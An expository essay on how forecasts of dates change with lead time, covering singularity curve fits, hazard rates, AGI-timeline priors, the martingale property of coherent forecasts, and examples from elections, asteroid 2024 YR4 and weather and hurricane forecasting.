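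*Hominid evolution* (2010), a paper on genetic and cultural evolution, uses a curve like the 1960 one, with a singularity around 2040, and mainly examines how well the curve describes the past. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev used a list of 27 milestones that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev took the rate of change to be one divided by the gap between milestones, fitted a curve by least squares and obtained a date of 2029. Like Johansen and Sornette, Korotayev does not expect anything to become infinite, and thinks the date more likely to mark the point after which change slows.

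Roodman treats uncertainty the most carefully. He uses gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks can delay or hasten that growth, so the same starting point can lead to many histories. The median date at which the model's economy becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Applied to population alone, the model gives 2175.

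Several of these dates fall within a few decades of each other, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The studies draw on overlapping data, and until about 1800 world economic growth was mostly population growth.

Roodman (2020) writes in a plain-language companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, that the estimate "sharpens" as the starting point moves forward. The median date is 1527 when projected from 10,000 BCE and 2047 when projected from 2019. As in the Charlemagne example, the early forecaster uses a model fitted to data from the whole period. Roodman also notes that the 16-year range leaves out uncertainty about which model structure is correct.

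A fairer comparison is to fit the model using only what was known at the time. With data up to 2000, Roodman's preferred model gives a median date of 2031 for the singularity, 31 years away. With data up to 2019 it gives 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted singularity came only three years closer in nineteen years.

The stated margins of error have not narrowed as the 1960 argument implies they should. An error of 15% of the time left until 2026 would have been about four years in 2001 and one year in 2020, but Johansen and Sornette gave a margin of ten years in 2001, and Roodman gave one of sixteen years in 2020. These margins come from different methods and are not strictly comparable, but the later forecasters had forty to sixty more years of data than von Foerster and colleagues and were, if anything, less sure of the date.

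## The case that some events give no sign of their nearness

Before some events, nothing observable changes, so a forecaster can take measurements for decades without learning how close the event is. A growth curve can't be used to date such an event, because that method requires the trend to indicate the date long in advance.

In a comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay about forecasting AI, a reader gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start, after fifty failures, and just before the roll that succeeds. The reader knows in advance that this last forecast will be far too long, but can't correct it because nothing distinguishes that roll from the others beforehand.

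### A constant hazard rate

An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a volcano's hazard rate is always 5% a year. The expected wait is one divided by the rate, or 20 years. If the rate applies continuously, the standard deviation of the wait equals its mean, so it is also 20 years. The 80% range for the wait is about 2 to 46 years.

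If the geologist comes back after ten quiet years, all of these figures are the same, counted from the new date. The expected date is now ten years later, and the range is just as wide. A real volcano may not behave like this, since pressure can build up inside it, but a radioactive atom does. An atom that has lasted a million years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

A forecast can also become less precise as the wait goes on. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very long waits are much more likely than they would be if the event occurred at a constant rate. In the standard example, a Pareto distribution, with an exponent of 3 and a minimum wait of ten years, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is (10/*t*)³, which is 1/8 at 20 years and 1/64 at 40. Someone who has already waited *t* years should expect to wait *t*/2 more, with a standard deviation of about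 0.87*t*.

| Years already waited | Constant rate of 5%: expected further wait (standard deviation) | Pareto, exponent 3: expected further wait (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (20) | 5 (9) |
| 20 | 20 (20) | 10 (17) |
| 40 | 20 (20) | 20 (35) |
| 80 | 20 (20) | 40 (69) |

Under the Pareto distribution the hazard rate is 3/*t*, so it falls from 30% per year at ten years to less than 4% per year at eighty. The longer the wait has lasted, the further away the event is likely to be, and the less precisely anyone can predict when it will come.

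This is consistent with the law of total variance, by which a forecaster's expected uncertainty cannot rise as information arrives. In both cases, the expected uncertainty falls only because it includes histories in which the event has already happened and a forecast is no longer needed. At the constant rate, the variance of the date is 400 at the start. Ten years later, there is a 39% chance that the volcano has erupted, leaving a variance of zero, and a 61% chance that it has not, leaving a variance of 400. The average is 243. In the Pareto case, the variance is 75 after ten years. By year 20, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the wait is still going on, but if it is, the variance has risen to 300. The average is therefore 37.5, half the year-ten figure, even though the variance has quadrupled for anyone still waiting.

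### When nobody knows the rate

For most real events the hazard rate is unknown, and each year without the event is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose the geologist thinks it equally likely that the volcano erupts at a rate of 10% a year or 1% a year. The expected wait is 55 years, the average of 10 and 100. After twenty quiet years, the probability of the slower rate has risen from 50% to 86%, because a volcano with the faster rate would probably have erupted by then. The expected further wait is now 87 years. The geologist knows more about the volcano's rate than at the start, but the expected eruption date is 52 years later than first estimated.

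Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession extends this reasoning to someone who knows nothing about the rate. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). The median number of further trials needed is *n* + 1, so someone who has waited 50 years has an even chance of waiting at least another 51.

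*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Davidson counted each calendar year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is far too optimistic for any ambitious research project.

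Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability and added a setting for how strongly each failure should count. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* is the number of "virtual successes", a measure of how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect with an initial chance of 1/100. After 100 failures it falls to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

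For AGI, Davidson preferred *v* = 1 and a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. After 64 years without success, that probability falls only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. Even so, the formula moves the median date two years later for every year without success, from 2255 for someone forecasting in 1956 to 2383 for someone forecasting at the end of 2020.

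The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, and rises to 15% if a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Davidson combined several versions and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer objected that "first trial" has no clear meaning for a technology like this, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson didn't claim that research literally consists of independent trials, and described the inputs as highly subjective.

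Davidson's model can't show that AGI will arrive without warning, because he deliberately left out any evidence of how close it is. Each year, the model's forecaster learns only whether AGI exists yet. Davidson listed this omission among the model's weaknesses and acknowledged that some people consider that evidence the most important.

Such evidence could make a large difference if success requires several steps. Suppose an invention needs four successive steps, each taking five years on average at a constant rate. The expected wait is 20 years, as it was for the volcano, but the standard deviation is only 10. A forecaster who can see that three of the steps are complete expects to wait another five years, with a standard deviation of five. One who can't tell how many steps there are, or which are complete, gets none of this benefit. Davidson tested models with several steps and no information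 about how many remained. The yearly chance of success was at first much lower than in the simple model, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. An invention that requires several steps therefore gives little extra warning unless forecasters can count the steps.

### Predicting an invention

There is a general reason to doubt that anyone can predict discoveries. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who predicted a discovery in detail would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel, who would have to explain what a wheel was and would thereby have invented it.

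Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, and it doesn't follow that the date is unpredictable too. People could describe what a flying machine would do long before anyone knew how to build one, and they could have guessed when it would come. The argument extends to dates only if nobody can judge how long it will take to find the missing knowledge without knowing what that knowledge is.

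Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues for a very similar view in the 2017 essay. He says that knowing AGI is decades away would require knowing which discoveries are missing and how hard they are to make, and that researchers probably won't understand this until they have nearly built AGI. After the next breakthrough, he argues, they still won't know how many more they need.

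Yudkowsky adds two reasons why experts' impressions are a poor guide. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so the work may feel no easier as the goal gets closer. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts know only what is typical for the field. He concludes that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. In his view, the best forecasters of past inventions were probably those who said the invention could arrive tomorrow or in decades, both when it was a day away and when it was decades away. This is almost the same forecast that a constant hazard rate would give.

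### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

The essay's main historical evidence is that two inventors misjudged what they were about to achieve. Yudkowsky writes that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away.

The remark survives in several versions. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own later account, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered it as "not within a thousand years". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both, and the fifty-year version appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. Wilbur was 34 at the time, so fifty years was about as long as he could expect to live. In every version, he thought flight was a long way off.

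He was discouraged because that summer's glider had produced too little lift. But Octave Chanute, an engineer at the camp, assured the brothers that their results were better than anyone had achieved before. The two men drew opposite conclusions from the same flights, which supports Yudkowsky's point that people cannot tell at the time which signs matter.

The events that followed support this case less well. That autumn the brothers tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found serious errors in the published figures. Their 1902 glider was about twice as efficient as any earlier one, and they made more than a thousand glides with it. By the end of 1902, anyone who knew of this work had good reason to think that powered flight was close. Wilbur's misjudgement therefore shows that an inventor can be badly wrong two years before an event, but it does not show that the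 evidence stayed the same until the event happened.

Yudkowsky's other example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the story, which comes from Szilard, a physicist who wanted to keep such research secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people might die.

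The number is right, but "impossible" is too strong, because Fermi gave the chain reaction one chance in ten. A single outcome can't show that this estimate was badly calibrated. Fermi specifically doubted whether a uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons when it splits to split others. Experiments that spring showed that it releases more than one on average, which made the chain reaction much more plausible. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he has lost the citation. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew how to produce a chain reaction three months before the reactor ran.

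The essay also mentions Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford was careful to limit the remark to the methods and knowledge of the time. He was therefore judging what was possible in 1933 rather than making a forecast. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction that September.

In these cases there were signs that the invention was near, but they came late and few people were in a position to see them. The cases therefore don't support the broader claim that inventions give no sign of their nearness. Most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima because governments had kept the work secret. Someone inside the project could have forecast the bomb far better in early 1945 than in 1939.

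### Smoke without an alarm

The essay's title refers to a somewhat different problem. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look frightened, and says a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm because every sign that it is near will be open to dispute.

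One reason is that the first impressive feats computers manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a milestone can reveal as much about the task as about the machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that a computer could play excellent chess without general methods. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better evidence of general progress, but that nobody could tell from it how many years remained until AGI. Records from a thousand planets like Earth might show that AGI reliably follows ten years after a victory at Go, but with only one planet nobody can check. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that computers have since passed several proposed milestones, including art and driving, without any broad agreement that AGI was imminent.

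In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the idea that people will sit in unchanging uncertainty until it is too late. She expects the evidence to keep changing until AGI arrives, and concern to build through discussion as a few people speak up and make it easier for others to do so. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that society has acted on other dangers without anything like one. For example, concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and led to national bans on the chemicals responsible. She advises reading the available signs and correcting for the social pressure to seem calm, rather than assuming that no better sign will ever come.

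A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that alarms may well be rare for most risks, but that this doesn't refute Yudkowsky and may be a reason to worry. That is a fair point about agreement, but Grace has the stronger argument about forecasting, because a sign can be informative without convincing everyone. A forecaster can use disputed evidence to move from 10% to 20%, and a series of such moves can narrow the range considerably without everyone ever agreeing. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky imagined sceptics, in the last years before AGI, pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, so forecasters have more evidence than they did then, whatever they conclude from it. However, Grace does not examine the cases of Wright and Fermi, and her examples are mostly dangers that scientists could study as they developed, which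 is easier than judging how close an invention is.

### Famous misjudgements as evidence

Wright and Fermi are famous because they succeeded, and people repeat their gloomy remarks because success followed so soon. Pessimists who were right are much less memorable. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away.

Optimists made mistakes as well. In a 1908 letter, Wright, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, recalls that three rivals in France had predicted that the French would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. Two years had passed since then, and they had not. (In the same letter Wilbur stands by a prediction of his own, that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently, although the fifty-year version of the 1901 story ends with him saying that he had avoided all predictions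 ever since.)

Expert opinion gives no sign of an invention's nearness only if experts call the invention far off about equally often whether it is near or far. Examples of experts who thought an imminent invention was far off aren't enough to show this. Suppose that 90% of experts say "decades away" when an invention is forty years off, and 30% say so when it is two years off. History would then contain plenty of remarks like Wilbur's, but expert opinion would still be informative. A forecaster who began by thinking the two dates equally likely, and then heard one expert say "decades away", should reduce the chance of the earlier date from 50% to 25%.

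A proper test would need forecasts made at known intervals before many inventions, along with forecasts of inventions that never came. Davidson's report draws on a list of 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete, which is a broader sample than two anecdotes. But the list doesn't record what the people working on those technologies expected along the way.

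## Can a forecaster expect to know more later without knowing more now?

When forecasters record how they expect their forecasts to change, readers can check whether those forecasts are consistent before the outcome is known. A geologist can consistently say, "My range for the eruption will be narrower next year." But it is inconsistent to say, "My expected date will be earlier next year," because a geologist who thinks next year's evidence will on average point to an earlier date already has a reason to move the date today.

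### Why an estimate should not drift

Suppose the geologist puts the chance of an eruption by 2050 at 40%, but expects to put it at 60% next year, on average. A ticket that pays $100 if the volcano erupts by 2050 is worth $40 to the geologist today, so selling one for $45 looks profitable. But the geologist expects to value the same ticket at $60 next year and to be willing to buy it back at that price. The geologist therefore expects to lose $15 on two trades that will each look fair or better at the time. The geologist can avoid this by raising today's estimate to the average of next year's possible estimates.

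Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale. For a forecaster's probability *p* of some event, the property is

E[*p* next year | what the forecaster knows today] = *p* today

The martingale property, that your probability today equals the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each, follows from the ordinary rules of probability for anyone who will revise by those rules. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the reflection principle. If you learned that your later probability for an event would be *r*, your probability today should be *r*. Averaging over the values that *r* might take gives the martingale property. The principle is plausible only if your later self will have more evidence and handle it well. Someone who expects to have forgotten the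 evidence by then, or to be drunk, has no reason to defer to their later probability.

A forecaster can meet both requirements and still predict the direction of a revision. For example, the volcano with a constant 5% hazard rate has an expected eruption date 20 years away. There is a 61% chance that it will still be quiet in ten years, in which case the geologist will have moved the expected date ten years later. There is a 39% chance that it will have erupted by then, on average 15.4 years earlier than expected. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out (0.61 × 10 and 0.39 × 15.4 are both about 6), so the geologist should not change the forecast now, even though it will probably move to a later date.

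A coherent forecaster's probability or mean today equals the average of its possible values tomorrow, weighted by their chances. This need not hold for medians, which public forecasts of distant events usually quote. Suppose the geologist gives the event a 60% chance of happening in 2040 and a 40% chance of happening in 2100, and will learn tomorrow which is right. The median is 2040 today and will be either 2040 or 2100 tomorrow, with a weighted average of 2064. The geologist can therefore coherently expect the median to move 24 years later on average, while the mean is 2064 today and is expected to be 2064 tomorrow.

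### Precision cannot be borrowed

The range behaves differently because the martingale property applies to the probability of each date separately. Today's whole distribution is therefore the average of the distributions the forecaster might have tomorrow. Suppose a survey tomorrow will show in which of four equally likely, consecutive five-year periods from 2050 through 2069 the volcano will erupt. The geologist knows that tomorrow's range will span five years but doesn't know which five, so today's forecast must average the four possibilities and cover all twenty years.

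So being confident that later forecasters will date an event precisely is no reason to trust a date proposed now. If the growth law in the 1960 doomsday paper had held, someone in 2016 could have dated the singularity to within about a year, but that would not have made the 1960 estimate any more precise.

### How much a forecast should move

The martingale property also limits how much a forecaster should expect to change their mind. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). They show that expected movement always equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This follows from applying the law of total variance to each revision in turn.

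No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the squared changes still to come in a forecast of *p* must add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). This average is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a squared change of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the squared changes total 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

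A forecaster who expects large swings therefore can't be confident now. For example, a forecast that goes from 90% to 50% and then to 100% has a movement of 0.41, more than four times the average for a forecast that starts at 90%. This can happen, but a forecaster who thinks it likely should not forecast 90%.

The same rule applies to dates, with uncertainty measured by the variance of the date. Suppose someone moves the expected date of an invention from 2050 to 2035 and then back to 2050. The squared changes sum to 450. If the forecaster's standard deviation was 30 years at the start, the variance was 900 and the movement is unremarkable. If it was 5 years, the variance was 25, and the forecaster was either very unlucky or far too sure of the first date. Nobody can tell these cases apart unless the forecaster stated a range, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of central estimates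 could be the likely result of rational revision.

A forecast can also drift in one direction for a long time and still be coherent. If a geologist starts with a 50% chance of an eruption before a deadline and lowers it by two percentage points in each of 25 quiet years, the squared changes sum to just 0.01. Each year, the geologist could have foreseen that a small drop was more likely than an eruption. The forecasts are coherent if the yearly chance of an eruption, which would have raised the forecast to 100%, was large enough to balance the drops.

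Augenblick and Rabin tested the rule on three large sets of forecasts. The first came from 3,408 volunteers who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In this test, excess movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, so a typical forecaster at 75% should have expected to give a lower probability next time. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a personal habit. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy. Even so, careless reporting is unlikely to explain the result, because the random errors would have to be implausibly large.

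In contrast, an algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning, made during 11,753 games, moved 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, covering more than 286,000 sporting events, moved about 5% too much after Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So the markets and the algorithm were fairly close to coherent, and the individuals less so. But passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is right, because someone who reasons flawlessly from irrelevant evidence would also pass.

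### Swings in election forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, had already used the martingale property to attack forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. His paper *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017) treats a forecast as the price of a contract that pays out if the candidate wins. If a forecaster's revisions are predictable, a trader can buy from the forecaster when the probability is too low and sell back later at a profit. Taleb concluded that when the result is very uncertain, the forecast should stay near 50% and hardly move, even if the polls do. He criticized forecasters for giving Donald Trump a chance of between 0.1% and 3%, and for revisions such as one from 48% to 15%.

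Clayton (2019) replied in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* that the conclusion does not follow. For a given lead in the polls, more uncertainty about how opinion will change pulls the forecast towards 50%, but volatile opinion also makes the polls move more, and the two effects roughly cancel. In Clayton's counterexample, a race starts level and support then wanders at random. Halfway to election day, a correct forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, however volatile opinion is.

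Clayton is right about the mathematics, and Augenblick and Rabin's rule shows how little one election can prove. A fall from 48% to 15% has a squared change of 0.11, less than half the total to expect from a forecast that starts at 48%. The best-known forecaster, FiveThirtyEight, had Hillary Clinton's chance ranging from 55% to 85% over the last five months. Each full swing across that range adds 0.09. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance of occurring if the forecaster is rational, and it would take 23 full swings to pass that mark. (They suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.31, or about fifteen swings.)

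Taleb had a better point about scoring. Forecasters usually judge themselves by the Brier score, which is calculated for each forecast separately and so doesn't measure whether the revisions make sense. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, describes two imaginary forecasting systems that each make an early and a late forecast of every event. Both are perfectly calibrated, and in both the average Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.16. But in one, the late forecasts that follow an early forecast of 60% average 44%. Anyone who noticed this could combine the two forecasts and lower the final score to 0.149.

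In a system without this fault, the latest forecast already contains everything useful in the earlier ones, so events given 90% a month ahead should happen as often as events given 90% a day ahead. Forecasters know more a day ahead, so they can often justify a forecast of 90% then, but they rarely can a month ahead.

A single series of forecasts can easily look like a violation by chance. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the US National Hurricane Center forecast the chance of winds above 34 knots in New York City during the 24 hours from the morning of 29 October. Regnier (2018) lists the daily figures as 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds did exceed 34 knots. The squared changes sum to 0.21, compared with an average of 0.12 for a forecast that starts at 14%. That difference is well within chance, so the steady rise is not strong evidence that the forecasters were slow to respond to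 new information. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of a Republican Senate majority that year fell from 42.5% in July to 4.7% on election day, yet their squared changes summed to about half the average. Detecting a real trend takes forecasts of many storms or many elections. In *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, Regnier develops tests for such collections and applies them to the hurricane center's forecasts.

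### An asteroid whose risk kept rising

Astronomers' estimates of the risk from a newly found asteroid often rise for weeks and then fall to zero. This is consistent with the martingale property, even though the pattern looks predictable, because the possible rises and falls average out to no change. If the asteroid could pass anywhere in a corridor 100 units wide, with every position equally likely, and the Earth takes up 1 unit of it, the risk is 1%. New observations then shrink the corridor to 40 units. There is a 40% chance that the Earth is still inside, in which case the risk rises to 1/40, or 2.5%. Otherwise it falls to zero. The average is 0.4 × 2.5%, which is still 1%.

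If the observations shrink the corridor only slightly, from 100 units to 90, the risk has a 90% chance of rising to 1.1% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero. With a series of small improvements, each new estimate is therefore likely to be higher than the last, until the risk drops to zero. An astronomer can foresee this pattern and still have no reason to raise the estimate in advance.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this course in early 2025. A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The risk passed 1% in late January, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). A full moon prevented new observations from 9 to 15 February. The table combines the figures in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant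 Threat* (2025) with the date of the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Risk of hitting the Earth | Risk of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |

The risk to the Earth fell gradually over several days because positions near the edge of a real corridor are less likely than those in the middle, and the Earth was moving towards the edge. The Moon was still inside the corridor, so the risk to it rose.

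On 18 February, the European Space Agency (2025) put the risk to the Earth at 2.8% and called the rise "an expected result". That is true if "expected" means likely, but not if it means that the average of the possible later estimates was above the estimate at the time. In that case, the agency should already have published a higher figure.

In 2025 astronomers predicted that in 2032 asteroid 2024 YR4 would be at −269,000 km along a line near the Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if its position was between −260,500 and −257,870 km. On a bell curve, that interval holds about 4% of the probability, which was the published risk. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports observations made with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The new predicted position was −280,610 km,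 with a standard deviation of 720 km, and the risk fell to zero.

The astronomers knew beforehand that these observations would help. They aimed to measure the asteroid's place in the sky about seven times more accurately than they could predict it. But until they had the images, the risk was still 4%. If the asteroid had been in line with the middle of the Moon, the same improvement in precision would have raised the risk to about 93%.

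### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

Some people expect to change their minds but don't adjust their current beliefs. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who worry little about a catastrophe caused by AI until they try a new model, and then worry much more. The increase is reasonable if the model is more capable than they expected, but if they expected it to be that capable, they should have been more worried already.

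Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly capable. They will put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They have an 80% chance of revising upwards by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of revising downwards by 32. Carlsmith warns that forecasters may underestimate how much seeing a capable model would worry them. If they guess that it would make them only 20% sure of catastrophe, when it would in fact make them 50% sure, their probability today will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, and they can expect it to rise.

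He also points out that nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability for something will grow by a factor of *x*. If the chance were higher, the average of their later probabilities would exceed today's. A person at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. In the asteroid example, the chance of going from 1% to 2.5% was 40%, the most this limit allows. A reader of the essay used the same reasoning to show that a forecaster's probability has less than a 0.5% chance to rise from 20% to 30% and fall back ten times.

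Carlsmith found this fault in his own earlier report, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened than that when they arrived, and decided that 5% had been too low.

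That correction assumes that the later fear would be a response to evidence. Carlsmith compares the later fear with a phobia of flying. Someone with the phobia knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board, but they should not raise their estimate now, because their later self will be less reliable. He says it is a judgment call whether fear of a future AI system is more like knowledge or more like the phobia. He mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen much more of the evidence, and he would also trust that self if it turned out to be less afraid.

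## How accuracy has changed with lead time in practice

A forecaster who would trust their later forecasts over their current one assumes that the later ones are better. Researchers can test that assumption against past forecasts, but good records are plentiful only for the weather and for political questions that resolve within about a year.

### Weather and hurricanes

Weather forecasters make predictions every day for known dates and soon find out whether they were right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models, measures its skill by how many days ahead it can forecast before the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions falls below 80%. By this measure, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found no clear recent improvement in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*. But the average error six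 days ahead had fallen to its lowest level yet. In the northern hemisphere, this happened even though the error from assuming no change in the weather had risen, so the weather had not simply become easier to predict.

Upgrading a forecast model can improve short-range forecasts much more than long-range ones. In November 2024 ECMWF upgraded its model, partly by making more use of temperature readings from weather stations. For the northern winter, the upgrade improved temperature forecast scores by 11% at one day ahead but only 2% at ten days, and wind speed scores by 12% and 6%.

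AI models have improved forecasts at longer lead times. They learn patterns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, in February 2025. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model. For rain, AIFS gains between half a day and a day of lead time, so its five-day forecast is about as good as the physics-based model's forecast for four to four and a half days.

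Forecasts have improved less beyond the medium range, which extends up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF's advisory committee saw no robust increase in skill at predicting unusually warm summer weather and unusually cold winter weather three and four weeks ahead. But the atmosphere and ocean have no single limit of predictability, and forecasters can predict some slow changes much earlier. NOAA, the US weather agency, predicted 2026's very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance, according to its *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

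An AI model from Google DeepMind is the strongest competitor to the official US hurricane forecasts. The table gives the average errors, in nautical miles, in both forecasts of storm positions in 2025 (Cangialosi and colleagues). It covers only occasions when both forecasts were available, so the official figures differ slightly from those for the whole season.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
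|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the AI model's advantage was largest at one to three days and had disappeared by day five. In the eastern Pacific, it had no advantage on the first day but was 22% better at five days. Each ocean had only about fifty or sixty five-day forecasts that season, too few to establish where AI helps most. In 2026 the model did even better at long lead times. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September its five-day errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones for both oceans combined. The Atlantic can't have contributed much to that figure, since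 NOAA counted only ten named storms there all season.

All these averages exclude forecasts for times when the storm no longer existed. In the Atlantic in 2025, that left 215 forecasts to check at twelve hours but only 64 at five days. Forecasters predict the positions of strong storms more accurately than those of weak ones, and strong storms probably last longer, so the five-day average may overstate accuracy.

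Part of the improvement as a storm approaches may also come from forecasters' earlier caution about changing their forecasts. Lowry explains that the hurricane center prefers gradual changes, knowingly giving up some accuracy, because people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model's errors were much smaller than the official ones, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next. Similarly, when economic forecasters react slowly to news, part of their later improvement comes from catching up.

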